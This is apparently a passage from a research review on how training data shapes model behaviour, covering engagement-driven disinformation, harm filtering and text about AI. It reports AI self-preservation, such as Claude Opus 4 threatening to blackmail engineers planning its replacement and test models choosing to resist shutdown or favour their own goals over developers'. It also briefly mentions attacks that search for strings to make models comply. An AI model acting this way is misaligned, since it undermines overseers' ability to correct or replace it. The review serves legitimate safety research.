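| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

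According to the abstract, a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviors. All three figures are for Qwen. Its rate of unsupported numbers nearly tripled, but from a low starting point, and Llama's rate fell by 29%. The increase in Qwen's harmful posts was about three per thousand, which could easily be chance, because its rate of harmful posts had already varied between 1.4% and 2.0% between runs before the training.

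The study also uses "disinformation" in an unusual way. GPT-4o flagged any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source, even if it was true, but did not flag false statements without numbers. In one example, an article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. Such an error matters to readers, but most people use "disinformation" to mean deliberate deception.

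The results for campaign speeches and sales pitches more consistently suggest harm. After training, both models used more populist language and added more unsupported numbers to speeches. They also made more misleading sales claims, such as describing a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

However, the abstract's figures for these tasks mix results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, which produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. The other two figures came from Qwen trained only on winning speeches, which gained 2.4% in vote share. The sales figures also combine two training methods. These mismatches don't reverse the finding, but they mean the abstract's figures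 can't be used to estimate how much falsehood accompanies a given gain in popularity.

### What a simulated audience can show

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. The characters in the main experiment had biographies. The paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. The figures below are average relative changes across both models and both training methods.

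| Behavior | Biographies | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in speeches | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Unsupported numbers in speeches | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Posts encouraging harmful acts | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Training for popularity made models more populist and their sales pitches more misleading with both audiences. The social media findings mostly did not hold with the second audience, although the models still got better at winning likes. Only Qwen trained with text feedback still used clearly more unsupported numbers in its posts.

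A simulated audience can show that a mechanism is possible. Training on an audience's choices made some models invent more facts, even though nobody rewarded them for doing so and their instructions prohibited it. Simulations also let researchers compare audiences cheaply and without exposing anyone to false posts.

GPT-4o-mini's choices can't show how real readers would respond. The model had to pick one of two posts, whereas a person can scroll past both. It also couldn't check a death toll against other news reports or reply angrily to correct it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented facts, which could reduce the problem.

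In El and Zou's one test with people, 38 participants compared product descriptions written by a model before and after training, and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it about as often. This is good evidence that the sales training worked on real people, although the reported significance is somewhat too strong because it treats each participant's roughly two dozen answers as independent. El and Zou didn't test social media posts or speeches with people, and they asked participants which description would make them more likely to buy, not whether they noticed any false claims.

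Companies already have better information about what real audiences reward. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to write ads that score well with a second model, which was trained to predict performance from data on real ads. The first model tended to write longer text, so the researchers added a penalty for length. They also saw signs that the model had begun to exploit flaws in the predictions instead of writing better ads.

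*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose training partly rewards responses that real users are predicted to react to. Because data on users' behavior were noisy, its developers relied mainly on a model of people's stated preferences between responses and used the predicted reactions as a supplement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated audience, built from the logged reactions of 2.5 million users, that can supply rewards for training other models. This audience should resemble real users more closely than GPT-4o-mini playing Dorothy does, though it can still be wrong about posts unlike any in the logs. Running El and Zou's checks on models before and after these kinds of training would show whether rewards based on real users' reactions also increase falsehoods.

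Even that wouldn't measure topic selection, because El and Zou gave the model one news article at a time. It could choose how to tell a story but not which story to tell. To test topic selection, researchers could give the model stories about a murder, a vaccine campaign and a change in the tax code, let it choose which to post about, and reward it for likes. They could then compare how often it chose the murder story before and after training.

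## Removing harmful and hostile text before training

Besides filtering for quality, developers can delete harmful or hostile text before training. They may choose what to remove by its subject, its wording or both, so the effect on a corpus's topics varies between filters.

### How a filter decides

A filter scores each document and removes those that score above a threshold. The score can come from a word list, a small trained classifier, or a language model following written instructions. To save money, developers often use a cheap method to approve most of the corpus and a more careful one to check the rest.

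O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter like this to remove biology text that could help somebody make a weapon. They had a language model extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need checking, and a classifier trained on 198,184 labeled documents reviewed the rest. In the text for the final phase of pretraining, the list flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

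In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5. They trained a small classifier on 10,000 pages that a GPT-4 model had scored, much like the classifier used for FineWeb-Edu. They also scored pages with a larger language model and used the higher of the two scores, because they were more worried about missing harmful pages than about flagging harmless ones.

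Harmful pages are rare, so even an accurate filter can remove more harmless pages than harmful ones. Suppose a corpus has a million pages, 1% of them are harmful, and a filter misjudges 5% of each kind. It removes 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful pages and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones, or about five harmless pages for each harmful one. Harmful pages fall from 1% of the corpus to about 0.05%.

A second classifier can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. This table applies if each classifier misjudges 5% of pages and their mistakes are independent.

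| Rule for removing a page | Harmful pages left | Harmless pages lost | Harmless share of removed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier flags it | 500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| Both classifiers flag it | 975 | 2,475 | 22% |
| Either classifier flags it | 25 | 96,525 | 91% |

Reviewing flagged pages, as O'Brien's team did with its final-phase text, works like the second rule, and taking the higher of two scores works like the third. A second check helps less than the table suggests, because real classifiers' mistakes aren't independent. For example, a sober history of a massacre could easily mislead both classifiers.

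A harm filter will probably make more mistakes on pages about crime than on pages about gardening, so the harmless pages it removes would come disproportionately from some topics. Losing 5% of the harmless pages would hardly matter if they were a random sample of the corpus. A later section covers whose writing filters wrongly remove.

### Partisan tweets without the hostility

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of removing hostile text, in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They further pretrained models from three families (GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Each model then wrote 1,000 sentences starting with "We are" and 1,000 starting with "They are", and a classifier labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

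The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 in the last column means that "They are" sentences were as likely to be negative as "We are" sentences. For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on human-written sentences from four web corpora and on real conversations between people and chatbots.

| Source of the sentences | "We are" more often positive | "They are" more often negative |
|---|---|---|
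| Web corpora | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Models before training on tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| Models after training on tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Odds ratios can sound larger than the percentage differences they represent. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, an odds ratio of 1.83 means that 31% of its "They are" sentences are negative, and a ratio of 6.50 means that 62% are. Hu and colleagues describe the models as roughly five times more hostile after the training, but the larger odds ratio is about 3.6 times the smaller one.

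To see whether particular sentences caused the change, the researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 model separately on seven versions of the tweets. They used word lists to find positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them". One version kept all of these sentences, and the other six removed half or all of the positive ones, the negative ones, or both.

Training on all the tweets greatly increased both biases, especially with the Republican tweets. Removing half of either kind of sentence made only a small difference, but removing all of one kind helped more. When the researchers removed all of both kinds, the biases were similar to those of the original GPT-2 or lower, and the model was almost as likely to write positively about "them" as about "us".

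A toxicity filter wouldn't have produced this result, because it would have kept self-praise such as "We are a leader in the fight." That sentence isn't abusive, but a model that learns to praise only its own side still treats the two sides differently.

Removing both kinds of sentences also took away GPT-2's general tendency to write positive sentences, according to an earlier version of the paper (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023). The filtered model's writing therefore differed from the original's, even though the two models were about equally biased.

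The experiment shows that removing training text can change a model's output, but the test closely matched the removed text. The researchers deleted negative sentences about "them" and then counted how many the model produced. Other openings, such as "They believe", gave similar results, but this doesn't show that the model would treat political opponents more fairly when summarizing the news. A sentence can also be negative without being hostile, as in "They are still waiting for clean water".

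In models without the extra training, topic doesn't seem to explain the hostility, since the results hardly changed when Hu and colleagues controlled for the topic of each sentence. Filtering out hostile sentences could therefore make a model less partisan while leaving it just as likely to bring up crime or scandal.

Post-training on people's preferences between answers also reduced both biases. A developer could therefore reduce hostility without changing the pretraining corpus, although many of the post-trained models still favored "us".

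### Training only on safe text

Removing all harmful text from the training data made models less safe in Maini and colleagues' experiments. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a corpus of educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. Every model then got the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, the researchers trained them on ordinary math problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

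The researchers included the math problems because training on harmless material can weaken safeguards, as it did with Llama in the experiment on popular tweets. Before the math training, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The paper describes their compliance rates as near zero, but also says that math training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which would mean it started at around 10%.

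In this table, each row from the third onward adds something to the row above it.

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests after math training |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scoring 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags marking harmful passages | about 8% |

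Strict filtering raised the compliance rate by 5 points, and every change that lowered the rate involved adding text. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Most of the web pages in the original corpus came from FineWeb-Edu, which was already filtered, so the comparison doesn't show how strictly filtering an ordinary crawl would affect the compliance rate.

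In one example of the rewriting step, the original page was a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. A language model turned it into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and why they were wrong. A topic-level ethics filter would have removed the subject, whereas rewriting keeps it and mostly changes the framing.

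Rewriting could increase how much of the corpus covers a grim subject. The researchers generated 100 billion tokens of rewritten text in a dozen formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. If a short caption about a lynching becomes a long conversation, the model trains on more text about lynching than it would have without the safety measures.

To make the refusals, a language model turned each of the most harmful pages into a dialogue in which somebody makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines and explains why. It then rewrote these dialogues as articles about ethics, which made up the moral education data. Adding safety-related text may not require filtering the rest of the corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which belongs with the next section's work on text about AI, adds synthetic documents to an existing mix.

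These additions seem to have had only small drawbacks. The models did about as well as the standard one on general tests. The paper's results show no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, although its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from refusing too much.

### When to introduce harmful subjects

A follow-up by much of the same team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about safe text. The researchers trained each model on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text throughout. The others were given the rewritten pages, refusals and tagged passages from the beginning or after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and were trained only on safe text until then.

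With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe at the end of pretraining. The safest models were those that got the additions after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After further training on math problems, starting the additions at 20% gave the best results.

The best starting point was different when the researchers used the tags to guide the output. During pretraining, they had inserted a tag at random places in harmful passages, so the models learned to predict it near such text. While a model writes, a program can generate several continuations and discard the half most likely to be followed by the tag. This method worked best when the tagged passages were included from the start of pretraining, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. However, models trained on them only from 20% or 60% of the way through were more resistant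 to an attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply.

The safe-only model also answered fewer trivia questions correctly, 6.0% compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the additions from the start. Their averages over seven tests were closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%. The trivia gap is consistent with a loss of factual knowledge from filtering, but the second model was also trained on a lot of synthetic educational text, which could have raised its score.

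Timing and quantity are hard to separate in this experiment, because a model that starts training on the added text later also gets less of it. Sam and colleagues point out that adding more of this text didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. The study also used the earlier paper's datasets and model design, so it isn't an independent replication of the finding that training on safe text alone is harmful.

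### Adding abusive text on purpose

An experiment that added abusive text to a clean corpus independently supports this. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on mixes of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

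They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Two were further training methods, one using good examples and the other using choices between better and worse answers. Another, called steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two tests. ToxiGen uses text about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts uses unfinished sentences that tend to provoke toxic endings.

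| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on choices | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

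Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. Any of the corrections made it less toxic than the clean model, though training on good examples made little difference. The best share of 4chan text was around 10–15%, and toxicity began to rise again at 20%.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. The researchers measured a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other:

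$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8, moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from informal speech. In a toy model, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. Training on more abusive text may therefore make the direction for abuse less entangled, so that developers can suppress abuse without damaging much else.

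The full-size models offered some support. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in one trained without it. The difference was only about one percentage point on average, but it was larger in the parts of the model that were best at detecting toxicity, which are the parts that steering uses.

Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model, so the last row of the table exaggerates its advantage. It is fairer to compare the clean model with strong steering to the 4chan model with medium steering, because they predicted ordinary text about equally well. In that comparison, the 4chan model scored much lower on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). With weak steering, the 4chan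 model did better on both tests and was almost no worse at predicting ordinary text.

The result supports keeping some toxic text only if the developer will correct the model after pretraining, because without correction the model would be more toxic. The experiment concerned abusive wording, so it can't show whether a corpus needs sober reports of murder, although the same mechanism might make violence easier to suppress in a model that has read about it.

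### How the dose changes the result

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how harmful output from image generators rises with small amounts of harmful training data. None of the text experiments above measured this for language models. They trained the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as pictures of violence, nudity or weapons. Each trained model produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content. The table gives the percentage of each model's images that a classifier labelled unsafe.

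| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Prompts seeking unsafe images | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Unsafe output rose fastest when the share of unsafe images in the training data was small. Raising that share from 0% to 1.2% added more than 3 points of unsafe output for each point of unsafe training data, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added only about 0.2. Halving a large share of unsafe images would therefore bring little improvement. The same may be true of hostile text, since removing half of the hostile tweets had little effect on GPT-2.

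The paper describes the 20.6% result as a 17-fold amplification of the 1.2% of unsafe images in the training data. This is misleading, because nine-tenths of the prompts asked for unsafe content. The model trained on no unsafe images still produced 16.6% unsafe images, so the unsafe training images added about 4 percentage points.

With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe regardless of the training data. This is a reason to doubt that a model will bring up violence unprompted just because its corpus contains more of it. But the evidence is indirect, because an image prompt usually specifies the subject, while a request for a short story or a news digest leaves the choice to the model.

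The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The researchers trained one model on 8 million images and another on 1 million, with the same 96,000 unsafe images in each set. The first model produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time and the second 26.2%. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the second was trained on each unsafe image more often. But doubling the training time while keeping the share fixed hardly changed how often a model produced unsafe images, which suggests that repetition wasn't the cause.

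However, a subject's share of the unsafe images didn't predict its influence. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that those images added to unsafe output. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. If text works the same way, counting the murder stories in a corpus won't show how much they affect the model.

Even when Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, the rate of unsafe output fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They think the model can combine harmless concepts into unsafe images. For example, a model trained on images of knives, people and red paint may be able to produce a picture of a stabbing without any in its training data.

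Later training also reduced the benefit of filtering. The researchers trained every model further on a small set of attractive images that four classifiers had all labeled safe. The rate for the model trained on no unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, while the rates for the other large-collection models rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The filtered model was still the safest, but its lead over the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The further training may have made the models better at drawing everything, including what the unsafe prompts described.

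### Knowledge is easier to remove than willingness

The effects of filtering lasted much longer when the aim was to remove specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without their biology filter. The models trained on filtered data showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

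The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, covering 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and modify, because developers can't block requests to a copy running on someone else's computer.

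By contrast, training on math problems was enough to make the model that had read only safe text comply with 43.8% of harmful requests. The two experiments used different models and tests, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a model can learn a specialized laboratory technique only from documents that describe it, and there may be few of them. If 40 documents explain a technique, a filter that catches 95% of them leaves two.

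A model's willingness to help with harm doesn't depend on any particular set of documents. A model can learn from recipes, homework answers and software manuals to follow instructions, and then write a threatening letter when asked. It can learn from novels, football forums and court transcripts how to insult people. A filter that catches 95% of ten million pages containing insults leaves 500,000, which is plenty to learn from.

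The image results fit this explanation. Unsafe training images had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, where a model has to learn what something looks like. They had no consistent effect on hate or self-harm, whose meaning depends more on context. This suggests that filtering works best on harms that a model needs specific examples to produce.

Most topic selection bias seems closer to a tendency than to a piece of knowledge. A model needs only a tendency to favor dramatic stories to put a murder first in a morning digest, and it could learn that from novels, film reviews and history books as well as from crime reports. Filtering out crime reports might therefore remove facts about particular crimes more reliably than it removes the tendency, though no one seems to have tested this.

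A filtered model can also still use information in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave their filtered models dangerous information. News services usually put current articles in the prompt for the model to choose from or summarize, and filtering the training corpus doesn't change what is in those articles.

### What a current developer filters

Developers now routinely filter large corpora for harmful content, usually in combination with other measures. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company filtered harmful content and personal information out of the pretraining data, then trained the model to reason about safety rules and to handle harmful requests, including attempts to trick it.

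In the company's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures can't show how much the filtering helped, because the report gives no results for a version of Beam trained on unfiltered data.

Web pages also made up only 40% of Beam's pretraining tokens. Most of the rest was computer code and material on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. If a filter removed a tenth of the web text and Reflection AI replaced it with more code, only 4% of the tokens would change. The company probably changed the overall mix of subjects more by choosing how much code and science to include than by filtering out harmful pages.

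## News and fiction about AI in training data

AI is one of the few subjects for which researchers have studied both skew in news coverage and how changing the amount of text on the subject in training data affects a model. The two kinds of study address somewhat different questions, since the news study examined the lessons that stories about AI convey, while the training experiments tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves.

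### What lesson a story draws

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares AI coverage in 12 English-language news outlets from January 2022 to September 2024. Four were North American: the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. The others were from China (two), India (three) and the Middle East (three), and included *China Daily*, the *Times of India* and Al Jazeera. GPT-4o listed three central topics for each of 48,201 articles that mentioned AI, and the researchers kept the 8,924 with AI among those topics. They used 4,000 of the rejected articles for comparison.

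Piper and Pearman asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to give the moral of each story in one sentence and then reduce it to one to three keywords. They counted a moral as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list of 13 that included "risk", "privacy" and "accountability".

Stories from North American outlets had cautionary morals 15.1 percentage points more often than stories from other regions. But North American outlets were also more negative about other subjects. The models rated about 33% of these outlets' AI stories and 41% of their comparison articles as negative, while no other region exceeded 15% for AI stories or 25% for comparison articles. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this negativity, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. After the adjustment, Middle Eastern outlets no longer differed detectably from North American ones, so the remaining gap came from China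 and India.

Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution reflects a generally negative style of news rather than a special worry about AI. This is less certain because the prompts in their appendix asked the models whether a story represents AI positively or negatively, not whether the article is negative overall. If the models answered the question as worded, adjusting for their answers partly removed the attitude to AI that the study was trying to explain. The question also hardly applies to the comparison articles.

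The labeling model mattered about as much as the country. GPT-4o's odds of giving a cautionary label were about half of Gemini's, similar to the difference between Indian or Chinese outlets and North American ones. The two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly to moderately. Still, the regional gap appeared with each model separately, and human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant (96% for GPT-4o and 82% for Gemini). But the raters judged keywords that a model had already chosen, so their ratings don't show which morals people would have drawn themselves. The list of cautionary words also includes "trust" and "responsibility", which could describe a story praising a company's careful engineers.

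The study measures framing rather than topic selection, and it has no outside standard for how cautionary the news should be. The keywords most typical of North American stories included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which mostly describe the conduct of people and companies. For example, a story about a firm that replaces its illustrators with software is cautionary, but it doesn't depict software that deceives people.

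### Acting like the AIs in the text

The training experiments concern only text in which an AI behaves badly. In a 2025 post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, the researcher Alex Turner warned that a model trained to predict text about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. "Misalignment" here means behavior that goes against what a model's developers or users intend, such as lying to them or resisting shutdown.

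The proposed mechanism is that a model learns during pretraining how scenes involving AI are likely to continue. Suppose a corpus contains many stories in which an engineer tells a computer that she will switch it off at midnight, and the computer locks her in. A model trained on these stories learns that resistance is a likely continuation. If a developer later tells the model that it is an AI and describes a plan to replace it, the model may continue the scene in the same way. Accounts of helpful AIs should have the opposite effect.

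Turner, who works at Google DeepMind, called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Its importance also depends on how much of the training data describes AIs misbehaving, which nobody seems to have measured properly.

### Four versions of the same corpus

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text with documents about AI removed and other documents repeated to fill the gap. A third got the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs behaving badly, and a fourth got the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs behaving well. The invented documents made up about 1% of the total in each case.

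The filter removed any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "large language model" or "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also removed any document that contained both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "dangerous", even if the document didn't connect them. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text. The researchers accepted many false positives in order to miss as little as possible, so the true share of text about AI was probably much lower.

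To measure behavior, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on writing about AI safety. Each put an AI in a difficult situation and offered a good action and a bad one. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers based the invented documents on 2,671 of these scenarios, which are the "matched" questions in the table. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook. The figures show how often each model chose the bad action.

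| Training text | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Accounts of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Accounts of good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Text about AI removed, good accounts added | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary web text was fairly close to guessing and didn't prefer the bad action. The accounts of bad AIs also had little effect when the researchers spread them throughout training, and no effect on the textbook questions.

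Timing strongly affected this result. When the researchers added accounts of bad AIs only in the last 1% of training, the model chose the bad action on 74% of the matched questions and 68% of the textbook ones. Adding accounts of good AIs at the same point lowered both rates to about 1%. The results of these late additions are the clearest evidence that text about AI can push a model's answers in either direction.

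All the models then got the same post-training on more than two million example conversations and about 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The good accounts still made a large difference afterward, but the advantage from removing text about AI shrank from 14 points to 4. The advantage was 10 points when the prompt described the models as AI assistants.

Surprisingly, the model trained on bad accounts throughout ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more examples of bad behavior may be easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with abusive posts from 4chan. But the model given the bad accounts at the end of training remained worse than the one trained on ordinary text, at 46% compared with 35%.

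A December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further training on harmless material undid the benefits of post-training in some models. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with far more data, and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The draft's best result, a bad-action rate of 4%, came from a model that had both remedies at once, but the later version separates them.

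### A near test of topic filtering

The filtered model is close to a direct test of the effect of removing a topic from training data. The researchers deleted documents mainly for their subject, trained a model from scratch on the rest of the corpus, and compared its behavior with that of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

Even so, the filter removed neutral articles about machine learning along with accounts of evil robots, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop from 45% to 31%. The filtered model may also have made better choices without learning anything about good conduct. It scored higher than the ordinary model on dark traits in a personality questionnaire. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers toward chance.

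The comparison also uses only one training run per condition. The ordinary model came from the researchers' earlier work on filtering biology text, and the order of the options affected its answers more than it affected the other models' answers. Because the researchers asked each question in both orders, this effect moves a score toward 50%. It probably explains only a small part of the 14-point gap.

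The main weakness of the added accounts is that they were synthetic and closely resembled the test. The researchers generated nearly 15 million documents, averaging about 2,800 good accounts for each matched question. The textbook questions guard against simple memorization, but the same model wrote them in the same format, and they cover similar dilemmas.

Tice and colleagues also rewrote public-domain novels to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories improved the answers much less than the tailored documents did. The researchers suggest this may be because most of a novel is about other things, or because a small model can't apply a lesson from such a different setting to a decision about its own shutdown.

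Choosing between two written options is also very different from taking action. The researchers acknowledge that their models weren't capable enough for more realistic tests. The good accounts didn't protect against every kind of harm. After further training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four main models gave broadly harmful answers to unrelated questions.

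AI is also an unusual topic because developers tell a model that it is an AI, so the model can treat stories about AIs as descriptions of its own role. Text about murder or heart disease can't affect its behavior as directly, because developers don't tell the model that it is a murderer or a heart patient. The experiment also didn't measure whether the filtered model wrote about AI less often, which would be more relevant to topic selection bias.

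### Tests at AI companies

Anthropic found a similar benefit in its own models. In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to blackmail fictional engineers who planned to replace it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, stories that weren't about blackmail or similar temptations also reduced misbehavior, so the training documents don't always need to closely resemble the test.

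Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic had traced the blackmail to fictional stories about AI, but the evidence for this is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats and didn't prepare the model to use tools on its own. They think Claude therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which fits this explanation. But they didn't train a model without science fiction, and adding good stories might help even if bad stories hadn't caused the blackmail.

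OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported much less encouraging results. Researchers trained two copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good or bad documents. They then trained both copies, and a third that had not been trained on the documents, to solve mathematics and programming problems.

On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly did about equally well, and both matched or beat the model trained on neither. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores didn't differ significantly, though the good documents did help on the blackmail test.

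OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AI in the text behaves. OpenAI's study is the strongest published evidence against applying the original result to practical systems. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI added the documents after pretraining, used far fewer of them and left out safety training. It also didn't test removing text about AI.

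### Objections and replies

Before these experiments, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that post-training matters much more than pretraining. The group has a stake in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AIs that deceive their makers. It pointed out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be rather than like the Terminator. It also cited an experiment in which documents describing Claude as a cheat made a model cheat more, but fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect.

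The lasting benefit of good accounts in *Alignment Pretraining* partly answers the AI Futures Project, but the post-training in that study wasn't designed to prevent deception or power-seeking. Other results in the paper support the project's view. Olmo 3, an open model of similar size that wasn't trained on the invented documents, chose the bad action 15% of the time, about as often as the model trained on good accounts. GPT-5.2, instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, chose it less than 1% of the time. Developers can evidently get good answers to these questions in other ways.

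The AI Futures Project also argued that if the effect turned out to be real, developers should clean their data rather than expect people to stop writing about the risks of AI. That seems right, since a developer can decide what to do with a story without preventing anyone from publishing it.

Another objection is that adding good accounts of AI might do harm. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026) speculates that a more capable model could recognize millions of documents as fabricated and come to distrust the people who made them. A reply to the post pointed out that there is no empirical evidence for this and that developers could label the documents as synthetic stories. The author supported labeling and agreed that the evidence was weak, but still thought the risk should be studied before developers use the method on a larger scale.

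### Removing a topic or balancing it

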